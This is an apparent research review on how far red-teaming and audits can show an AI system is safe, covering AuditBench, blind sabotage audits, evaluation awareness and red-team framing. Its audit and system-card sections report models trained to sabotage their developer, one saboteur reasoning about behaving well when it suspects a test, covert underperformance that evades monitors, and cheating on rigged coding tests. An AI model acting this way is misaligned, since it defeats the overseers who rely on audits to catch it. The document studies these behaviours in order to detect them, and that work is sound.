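Jones and colleagues tested the method on generated requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 requests for each. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so the forecasts outside the factor of ten must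 have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which is easy to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same help. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies and looked for a keyword. The forecast was right 75% of the time about whether the worst probability would exceed one half. They didn't test what happens when the kind of input changes between testing and use, and they point out that real attackers adapt to the model.

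*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains how the forecast goes wrong. Having only a few top scores adds noise, which tends to make the forecast too high. If the tail curves instead of following a straight line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. The most dangerous error occurs when the sample happens to lack a rare kind of input. The line then describes only the common inputs, and the forecast can be far too low.

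Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

One proposal is to train the model so that its worst scores in real use can be forecast from a test. Each training step splits a set of inputs at random into a small group, which stands in for the test, and a large group, which stands in for real use. The step then forecasts the large group's worst scores from the small group and adjusts the model to reduce the error.

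This can backfire, because a model can also become predictable by failing more often. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, training without a safeguard cut the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore let a score influence training only when that would lower the score. With this restriction, training cut the squared forecast error of a 600-million-parameter language model in the password game by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. In a second setting, where an agent had to cross a grid and avoid traps that appeared only in rare layouts, the error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as from simply training the agent to do better.

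The results are promising but narrow. The researchers designed both main tests so that the untrained model's forecast would usually fail, leaving plenty of room for improvement. They trained language models of no more than 8 billion parameters and tested them on new inputs of the same kinds as those in training. A milder version of the method, which changed the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

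A model might also learn to lower the score without becoming safer. The score in the password game depended only on the first word of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. In a test with 8,064 longer replies, the original version of a 4-billion-parameter model leaked the password 388 times, and the trained version never did.

### When finding nothing amounts to proof

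A search that finds no counterexample proves a claim if it covers every input in the domain. A deterministic system that takes 20 yes-or-no answers has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as inputs get larger. VGG-16, a common image classifier, takes 150,528 colour values per picture. If each value could change by up to two steps out of 255 in either direction, the number of variations on a single photograph would have more than 105,000 digits.

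*Formal verification* calculates what the system can do on a whole region of inputs instead of trying them one by one. For example, a tiny network might take two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, compute u = max(0, a + b) and v = max(0, a − b), and output u − v. The claim to verify is that the output never falls below −0.5.

Since u is at least 0 and v is at most 1, the output is at least −1, which isn't enough to prove the claim. The verifier can then split the region in two at a = 0.5. When a is at most 0.5, v is also at most 0.5, so the output is at least −0.5. When a is at least 0.5, so is u, and v is still at most 1, so the output is again at least −0.5. These two calculations cover infinitely many inputs and prove the claim. The leading tools work similarly, with tighter bounds and many more splits, and the number of splits they need is one reason large networks are hard to verify.

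*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes problems in which a verification tool has a limited time to prove that a network satisfies a property or find an input that violates it. Some properties cover wide ranges of inputs. For example, small networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part must give a figure within an expected range for certain sensor readings. Many other properties cover only small changes to one picture.

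Feasibility depends on more than the number of parameters. One problem set uses VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, more than the 86 million in each chess model, but it covers only changes to the pixels of particular images. The transformers in the competition, which use the same basic design as language models, are much smaller, with two or three layers. They classify small pictures with about 60% accuracy, and the problems allow each colour value to change by at most one step out of 255. No tool in the competition attempts anything like "every legal game of chess" for a large model.

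Even a successful proof is about an idealised network, because verifiers usually reason about exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. A result very close to the limit can switch between satisfying and violating the property when the rounding changes. Under earlier rules, the organisers could in principle accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it, because they allowed counterexamples that broke the stated conditions slightly. In 2026 they required every counterexample to satisfy the input conditions exactly and re-ran each one in the same fixed software environment. If the network's output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still got its points, but the result did not count against a rival's proof.

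A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible reply a nonzero probability. In exact arithmetic, the claim that such a model never gives a forbidden reply is therefore practically always false, so only claims about the probability of forbidden replies are worth proving.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on the probability of a bad reply, one prompt at a time. Its program builds a tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and a judge passes or fails each completed reply. Suppose the replies that passed so far account for 70% of the total probability, and those that failed account for 0.5%. The remaining 29.5% could pass or fail, so the probability of a bad reply is between 0.5% and 30%. These limits hold whenever the search stops, and they narrow as it continues.

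Wadhwa and colleagues ran this on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, far larger than the networks in the competition. BEAVER ran the model fewer times than a sampling-based method and proved that up to 7.6 times as many prompts exceeded the allowed risk. But narrowing the limits to a single figure would require following every possible reply, and the number of replies grows exponentially with their length. The proof also depends on the judge, which can be another language model as long as it always gives the same verdict on the same reply.

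Extending such proofs to a claim about many prompts again relies on random sampling. Wadhwa and colleagues drew adversarial instructions at random, ran BEAVER on each, and calculated a confidence interval for the share that were too risky. With 95% confidence, that share was at least 42% for every model and task. The figure for the whole distribution is still an estimate, even though the verdict on each sampled prompt is proven.

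## Measuring how strong the opponent is

With a clean random sample, the severity of a test depends only on the failure rate and the number of draws, not on where in the domain the failures lie. The severity of an adaptive search cannot be calculated this way, because its chance of reaching a failing input also depends on how the search moves and where the failures are.

Suppose two chatbots each fail on one prompt in a million. One gives a forbidden reply after a long appeal to medical authority, and a judge scores its replies to shorter appeals as slightly worse than usual. A guided search can follow those scores and reach the failure in a few dozen steps. The other chatbot fails only when the prompt contains one particular nonsense word, and its replies to other prompts contain no clues to that word. The same search could run for a year without finding it.

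Testers have to measure how strong a search is by running it on systems whose faults they already know. Researchers did this in experiments where language models tried to break faulty programs, and they now do it with chatbots.

### Known faults and clean systems

A *planted flaw* is a fault that someone puts into a system to see whether a testing method finds it. The method's *detection rate* is the share of flawed systems in which it finds the fault, and this estimates q₁ in the likelihood ratio. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean systems in which it reports a fault, and this estimates q₀. Doctors need the same two rates to interpret a screening test.

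Suppose an auditor raises an alarm on 18 of 20 flawed models and 12 of 20 clean ones. An alarm then multiplies the odds of a flaw by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If the auditor had raised an alarm on just one clean model, the detection rate would still be 90%, but an alarm would multiply the odds by 18.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained five small language models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the replies. One, for example, then stopped warning users about obvious dangers. They also trained a control for each model to behave well in all circumstances. They then collected 100 replies from each of the ten models to each of ten known attacks. Some attacks wrote the first words of the model's reply for it, and others asked it to speak as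 a character other than an assistant. Each attack produced the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates in each flawed model and its control, so the likelihood ratio was about 1. A tester who had tried the attacks only on the flawed models could have mistaken every bad reply for a detection.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the largest set of planted flaws for this purpose, *AuditBench*. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 that had one of these behaviours.

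The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations that had found the behaviour in PRISM-4. The resulting models sometimes admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. The milder version trained the models on replies with the confessions removed, and the stricter version also penalised confessions. With fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training, this gave 56 models.

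The opponent was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could set the target's instructions, send messages and continue conversations. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a judge model counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for 896 runs per set.

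| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| A helper model that writes many passages of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes many prompts, each with the first words of the target's reply | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
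| Summaries of 50 conversations held by Petri, the automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A change to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper models made a difference because the agent used its tools badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation without a helper, the agent never tried it. Other tools distracted it. When it read the Petri summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

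The model that flattered Anthropic's researchers behaved normally with everyone else, so the agent rarely noticed the flattery when it asked ordinary questions. A tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation helped expose it. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, as many users in its training data had. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the flattery in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

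The agent's success rate depended at least as much on how the researchers planted the behaviour as on which tool it used. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder concealment training, but in 22.2% on models that had learned it from conversations and had the stricter training. On the second group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than no tool, and none raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool's overall success rate of 58.0% came mainly from the document-trained models, where it was above 80%. That tool has the model continue plain text, which resembles what those models did in training and may be why it worked so well on them.

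The 58.0% detection rate is specific to this mixture of models. To estimate the chance of catching a flaw in a new model, a tester has to guess which group the model would resemble.

### Repeated runs

If each run of the plain agent had an independent 35.5% chance of success, the chance of finding the behaviour at least once in four runs would be 1 − 0.645⁴, or 83%. The runs are not independent in this way, because the agent finds some behaviours easily and rarely finds others. It found the model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, and the habit of deferring to users who were wrong in 17 of 64. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs.

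Four runs would almost certainly find the first habit, and would find the second about 71% of the time and the third about 23% of the time, for an average of 65%. Assuming four independent runs, each with the average single-run success rate of 42%, would have given 89%. Even the 71% is probably too high, because the 64 runs cover four different models, and the habit may have been easier to find in some than in others.

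For the whole benchmark, the true figure for four runs must lie between 35.5% and 83%. It would be 35.5% if the agent always found the behaviour in some models and never in the rest.

The same clustering limits what 896 runs can show about other flaws. If the runs were independent, the margin of error around 35.5% would be about three points. If the agent either always or never found each behaviour, the runs would be only as informative about new behaviours as 14 trials, and the margin would be about 25 points.

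### Ten guesses and no clean models

An auditor that must list ten faults will list ten even for a model that has none, so if we counted every listed fault as an alarm, the false-alarm rate would be 100%. AuditBench contains no clean models, so it does not measure the false-alarm rate.

Even the success rate includes some luck. An auditor who knew the 14 behaviours in advance and guessed the same ten every time, without talking to any model, would succeed on 71% of the models (10/14), which is higher than the rate for the best tool in the table. The agent presumably had no such list, but a guess such as "it flatters users" fits many chatbots, and flattery is one of the 14 planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues also left the original model's own quirks in place, so some guesses the judge marked wrong may have described real behaviour.

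None of this matters much for their main purpose of comparing tools, since every tool gets ten guesses, but it does matter to someone calculating how much an audit should change their mind. A simple remedy would be to run the same agent on the original Llama model in the role of PRISM-4 and count how often the agent's ten guesses include each behaviour by chance.

### Blind audits

Anthropic has run a smaller exercise that did include clean models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's pre-release audit would detect a model that was sabotaging the company. They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. They instructed it to sabotage that work, recorded what it did, removed the instructions from the record, and trained three models on the edited record.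 These saboteurs sometimes deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers in tasks for Anthropic, but the researchers did not train them to hide it. The two clean models were the starting model and a version trained on documents derived from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 seed instructions. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar part in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the five models without knowing which were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the two clean models.

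Detecting all three saboteurs with no false alarms on two clean models is encouraging, but the sample is small. A method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch three out of three about one time in 20, and a method that wrongly flags 77% of clean models would flag neither of two about as often. The three saboteurs also came from one starting model by similar methods, so they are weaker evidence than three separate kinds of flaw would be.

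The result applies to Petri and Bowman together. Petri's summary and average scores exposed only the most blatant saboteur. For the other two, the scores and summaries of individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage, but it did not stand out in averages over thousands of conversations because all five models misbehaved erratically. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A developer who relied on the averages would have a much weaker audit than this experiment suggests.

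In an earlier exercise in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting errors in the scores that training uses as rewards, and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri and colleagues report that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. This is good evidence that skilled people could find that flaw, but little evidence about other flaws. The same people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer, which is one reason researchers now use agents as auditors. In another 2025 exercise, ordinary conversation was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of ability.

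### Whether planted flaws are easier to find than real ones

All these detection rates come from faults that researchers put in deliberately. Faults that arise by accident in ordinary training may be harder to find, and if so, the measured rates are too high.

There is good evidence for this worry. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its internal activity, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit than ones whose faults emerged more diffusely. When one of the models Anthropic trained to sabotage was given the words "The next time I'm deployed" to continue, it wrote that it planned to sabotage the company with vulnerabilities and backdoors. Treutlein and colleagues think such confessions may occur only in models trained the way theirs were. But Bowman also found overt acts of sabotage by all three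 models, so his verdicts probably did not depend on the confessions.

Planting a hidden behaviour can also leave accidental traces in a model. In the first version of AuditBench, a mistake in the data for the stricter concealment training taught some models to write the user's next message after their own reply. The fault appeared in about a fifth of the transcripts the researchers checked, almost always in models with the stricter training. An auditor could have used it to recognise those models without learning anything about the hidden behaviour. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

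Yet planting a flaw can also make it harder to find, as *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows. Its 80 small models were "model organisms", the usual name for models with planted flaws. Each followed a hidden rule for a decision such as whether to buy a car. The original training had taught these models to answer only "yes" or "no", so when an auditor asked one to explain its decision, it gave no reasons. The models' chat quality had also fallen to 85.7% of the original model's.

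Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 models on the same rules by a different method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and the models recovered much of their lost ability. They then tested nine tools for working out the hidden rule. The logit lens, which shows the words that look most likely partway through a model's calculation, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models with planted quirks, it also worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). These are only correlations, but they suggest that some tools can miss a model's flaw simply because the model is damaged.

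The most direct way to answer the objection is to try a method on planted flaws and then on natural ones. Kane and colleagues did this with a method that trains a model further on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small random share of its trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily than one learning it from scratch. The method separated their five flawed models from the controls, which the ten attacks had failed to do. It also separated seven AuditBench models, in versions built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, from the original Qwen3-14B. They had first dropped AuditBench models that did not show their planted behaviour clearly enough, which was sensible because those models could not fairly test whether the method detects it.

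Other researchers had already discovered the natural flaws. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several rounds of conversation, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run. When Kane and colleagues allowed only 5% of the Qwen model's trainable parameters to change, its false claims of running code reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large automated search had failed to elicit from the model.

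So at least one method has worked on both planted and natural flaws. But such a comparison can only include natural flaws that somebody has already found. The method also requires the tester to guess the behaviour, though not the situation that triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

The bias could therefore be in either direction, and its size is unknown. Anyone who needs a cautious figure can plant flaws in several ways and use the lowest detection rate. For AuditBench, that would be close to 22.2%, the rate for the hardest group.

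### When the model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It can make a detection rate measured on planted flaws misleading, even if those flaws are as subtle as real ones. AuditBench's models and Anthropic's saboteurs were not trained to behave better during tests, and a model that did so would be much harder to catch.

Suppose a model never misbehaves in conversations it recognises as tests, but misbehaves in 1% of the others. If it never recognises a test, an audit of 2,100 independent conversations will almost certainly catch the misbehaviour. The chance drops to about 65% if the model recognises 95% of the test conversations, and to about 10% if it recognises 99.5%. A larger audit doesn't help if the model recognises all of them.

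One of the saboteurs came close to this. In a simulated emergency, a supposed manager demanded that it release another AI model without authorisation. In its private reasoning, the saboteur stated a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, then considered whether the scene was a test and noted that, if so, refusing might earn it more freedom to do damage later. It refused, and an auditor who saw only its replies would have recorded good behaviour, but the audit also covered its reasoning.

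Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by how often a model says it suspects a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity they associated with suspicion, the model mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more, but it remained at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models. So awareness explained only some of its improvement.

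A model can recognise a test without saying so, so its statements set only a lower limit on what it recognises. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol said it was being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise tests less often or just mention them less often, and we can't tell which from the percentages.

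### More realistic tests

If models spot tests because they look artificial, testers can try to make them look real. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of clue. Some come from the surroundings, such as an implausible user or a tool that returns inconsistent results, and testers can remove these. Others come from the task itself. For example, a test of whether a model abuses unusual authority has to give it that authority, even if that looks suspicious.

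Anthropic added a second model that checks each of the auditor's messages and asks for a rewrite if the message seems unrealistic. Anthropic also rewrote the seed instructions to give more background and make the opportunities to misbehave less obvious. On Claude models, the two changes together cut spoken evaluation awareness by 47.3% (the median relative drop). The checker alone cut it by 37.2%, and the new instructions alone by 21.7%.

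Most of the models misbehaved about as often after the test was made more realistic, but several took fewer drastic, unrequested actions. When the researchers read those conversations, they found that some models had missed the opportunity to act, which now came later and among more mundane material. A more realistic test can therefore be a weaker one, and a lower rate of misbehaviour on it does not necessarily mean that the models are better behaved.

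*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a judge model that sees a transcript of a test beside a transcript of real use and has to pick out the real one. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge wrongly picks the test, so it doesn't depend on the tested model's own statements. The rate would be 50% if the judge could not tell the transcripts apart.

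Their audits tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cheat when asked to fix a program that had to pass an impossible test, which it was told not to alter. The realism win rate was 4.6% with the ordinary version of Petri and 32.8% when the auditor could borrow instructions, tools and code from real products. The rate of cheating did not change significantly.

This is only weak evidence that evaluation awareness has little effect on cheating. With 50 audits under each condition, a difference of as much as 20 percentage points could have gone unnoticed if the rate was near one half. The judge still recognised the test about two-thirds of the time, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that models may change their behaviour only when they are almost certain that they are being tested. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the difference was well within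 the margin of error.

The method also failed where realism matters most, in a scene where a model learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. The realism win rate stayed near 0% even with the borrowed material. Rewriting the scene raised it to 15.0%, and adding the material to the rewritten scene raised it to 19.3%. The judge was also suspicious of real conversations that were harmful or strange. A model may therefore mistake a real emergency for a test, so behaviour that testers see in an implausible scene could also occur in real use.

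Researchers have since let the model under test criticise the auditor's messages and choose the most realistic version of each. This tripled the realism win rate for three of the four models they tried and roughly halved spoken awareness of being tested. The win rate remained below 50%. After the change, two Claude models behaved slightly worse and GPT-5.5 slightly better, so awareness doesn't seem to affect every developer's models in the same way.

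### What recent system cards report

Evaluation awareness was once a curiosity but is now a reason to distrust some results altogether. According to a forum post by Ivanov, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Apollo Research cited the model's strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines *metagaming* as reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI calls it oversight gaming when the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is supposed to mean. OpenAI counts metagaming only when it appears in the model's written reasoning. It also found that this model was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating material in it, so a fall in the count would be hard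 to interpret.

In one test, OpenAI gave the models difficult hacking problems and left an illegitimate shortcut in the surrounding software. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use the shortcut most of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But in at least half of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra mentioned in its reasoning how it would be graded, so it may have recognised that the shortcut was a trap rather than being better behaved.

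The same card describes a measurement with planted flaws, which the researchers planted by instructing the model instead of training it. When they told the model to underperform in evaluations without being caught, it evaded their monitors. It could also sometimes evade them when told to carry out sabotage. Transformer quotes OpenAI as saying that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The detection rate for that flaw is close to zero, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the flaw is absent.

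GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes both findings from OpenAI's system card and infers that, unless OpenAI changes course, future versions will always detect when they are being tested. His inference goes further than the findings, which compare two models and don't show that either always detects a test.

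Low rates of misbehaviour could become a warning sign. In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. This reasoning can be sound. If better training would produce a sudden drop to almost no misbehaviour 10% of the time, and learned evasion would produce one 50% of the time, then seeing the drop would multiply the odds of evasion relative to better training by five. If the two figures were reversed, the same drop would be reassuring. METR thinks that evaluators need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell whether a drop comes from better training or evasion.

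Testers could measure the problem by planting evaluation awareness along with the flaw, which Treutlein and colleagues propose as future work. The closest existing measurement is by Kane and colleagues. Their flawed models misbehaved only when nobody seemed to be checking, and the ten attacks could not distinguish them from the clean models.

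## What a red-team evaluation can claim about a deployed system

Suppose a company hires a red team to attack its customer-service chatbot. After two weeks, the team reports that it never got the chatbot to give dangerous instructions, and the company releases the chatbot and announces that it is safe. Getting from the report to the announcement involves several increasingly strong claims, each of which needs an additional assumption.

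| Claim | What it assumes in addition |
|---|---|
| This opponent found no failure in this version | The judge missed few failures |
| This version rarely fails when this opponent attacks it | The search would probably have found a failure if there were many |
| The product rarely fails on inputs like these | The product behaves like the version tested |
| The product rarely fails on the inputs it receives | Users send the same kind of inputs |
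| The product withstands real attackers | The red team was at least as able as they are |
| The product still withstands them today | Nothing relevant has changed since the test |
| The product is safe enough | The remaining failures do no more harm than is acceptable |

Testing cannot settle the question in the last row, because someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, notes that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

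### The same system

A red team often attacks a model on its own, while customers use it inside a product with its own instructions, tools and filters. These differences can make the product safer or more dangerous. A filter that only blocks replies makes harmful text less likely, so a clean result on the unfiltered model would, if anything, understate the product's safety. But access to a database can let the model delete a customer's records, which it could not do by writing text alone. A tester who cannot test the product itself should list the differences and argue whether each one makes the product safer or more dangerous than the model tested.

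Identical software may still not be enough, because a model that recognises a test can behave differently in use.

### The same kind of inputs

Finding no failures on one distribution of inputs places no limit on the failure rate under another. Kaur shows this with a simple construction. Suppose a system fails on every input in some region A and nowhere else. If A is very rare under the test distribution Q and very common under the distribution of inputs in use, P, the test will almost certainly find no failures, and the system will fail almost all the time in use. For example, a chatbot might refuse every harmful request in English and comply with every one in Welsh. A test written in English would miss this failure, however many prompts it contained.

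To estimate the failure rate in use from the failure rate in the test, the tester needs an assumption linking the two input distributions. For example, the tester could assume that no kind of input is more than c times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most c times the failure rate in the test. If 520 test prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the test's failure rate is 0.57%, so the bound for real use is 5.7% if c is 10. If c is 200, the bound is above 100% and therefore uninformative. If the test leaves out a kind of input that occurs in use, no finite c satisfies the assumption.

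Kaur also measured how far two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from ordinary use, represented by 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. Kaur scored the similarity between texts in two ways, by the words they share and by a neural network's representation of their meaning. Benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 and 0.19 when compared with each other, but only 0.057 and 0.055 when compared with the real queries. On two other measures, which compare whole collections, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from ordinary use.

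The threefold gap in similarity is less surprising than it looks, because benchmark prompts share a subject. Prompts about cooking would also resemble each other more than they resembled general conversation. Kaur notes that the measurement covers only ordinary use. Real traffic also includes deliberate attacks, which benchmark prompts might closely resemble, as their designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

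### An opponent at least as able as real ones

A red team's failure to misuse its own developer's model does not show that nobody else can, because a real attacker may put in much more effort. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make this point in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach. To compensate, they propose giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version of the system with looser ones. They also want the red team to be separate from the people who built the safeguards, since a team made up of those people may have the same blind spots it had when building them.

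A team's ability also depends on what someone tells it to do. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. Some instructions asked for little more than bad behaviour of any kind, and others contained a detailed list of harms. To see how much this matters, the researchers kept the attacker fixed and varied its instructions:

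1. They took the instructions from five real exercises with human red-teamers, run by organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute.
2. A language model rewrote each one to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy. It named the harm broadly, more narrowly, or down to one specific example. This gave 45 sets of instructions.
3. One attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set, and a standard automated method refined them against each of five open models.
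4. A judge model scored the replies. Of 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave a usable result.

| Instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / with a specific example | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With / without examples of attacks or harms | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With / without a definition of harm | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Attacks succeeded 1.5 times as often when the instructions included examples, but this evidence is weaker than the number of attacks suggests. The researchers assigned only the type of harm and the level of detail. Examples and definitions were already part of the original instructions, so these comparisons are between groups of templates, and there were only five templates. Another feature of the templates with examples could explain the difference.

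The average for level of detail also doesn't show that the effect of detail depended on the type of harm. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions named a physical harm or a harm to autonomy more precisely. The most specific instructions did best only for psychological harm. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general and 5.3% when they named one extreme example. An attacker told to pursue physical harm in general can choose milder requests, so the two figures probably support different claims about the same model.

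Feffer and colleagues estimate that changing the type of harm typically shifts the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. They conclude that instructions matter nearly as much as the model. But the type of harm is part of what the exercise tests as well as part of its instructions, and the original template shifted the odds by a factor of only 1.16 after the statistical model accounted for examples and definitions. The five target models also came from just two developers, so the choice of model might matter more across the whole market. The main patterns appeared again when a proprietary model served as attacker and then as target, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment with human red-teamers.

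If a red team was told to look for one harm, a clean result provides little evidence about other harms. Feffer and colleagues therefore argue that the team's instructions are part of the method, and that readers cannot interpret an attack success rate published without them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also states that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that red teams often miss faults, especially when they have limited access or resources. They add that the team's make-up, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can change the outcome.

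### Whether red teaming can support assurance

Some critics think red teaming is too loosely defined to show that anything is safe. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes it as lacking "a coherent theoretical foundation", although it usually seems meant to cover every harm a system might cause. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the field has not agreed on what red teaming covers, how to organise it or how to assess the results, so it may sometimes be more of a performance than a way of reducing risk. Chouldechova and colleagues quote a stronger criticism by Friedler and others, who studied a public red-teaming event in 2023 and concluded that red teaming cannot effectively assess the harms that arise when people use AI in society.

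Defenders can reply that red teaming is meant to discover faults and does so well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it empirically effective at identifying vulnerabilities. Chouldechova and colleagues quote Anthropic describing it as a "qualitative approach" that can come before quantitative evaluations. A red team might then find a new kind of failure, and someone else would measure how common it is.

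This reply is partly right, because a valid counterexample counts however informally someone found it. But anyone who makes it concedes the critics' main point about assurance. If the purpose of red teaming is to find failures, a developer cannot cite finding none as evidence of safety without showing how likely the team was to find them. The criticism is weaker against an exercise with a stated claim, opponent and set of inputs, because the loose definition of "red teaming" does not make that exercise's results less precise.

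### How a safety case uses the results

A *safety case* is an argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm if it answered every request. The developer therefore trains it to refuse harmful requests, adds filters and bans suspicious accounts. The top-level claim is that with these safeguards the assistant does not raise the risk above a threshold T.

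The red team in this example measures the effort needed to get past an assistant's safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the path to harm, and each red-teamer tries to get the protected assistant to fulfil them. The developer records how many requests each person has got the assistant to fulfil after a given time, grading each reply from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant). Bans would keep interrupting the red-teamers, so in the main test the developer lets them continue and adds the time they would have lost to a ban, which a second team estimates separately. The result is a curve E(r), the time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests.

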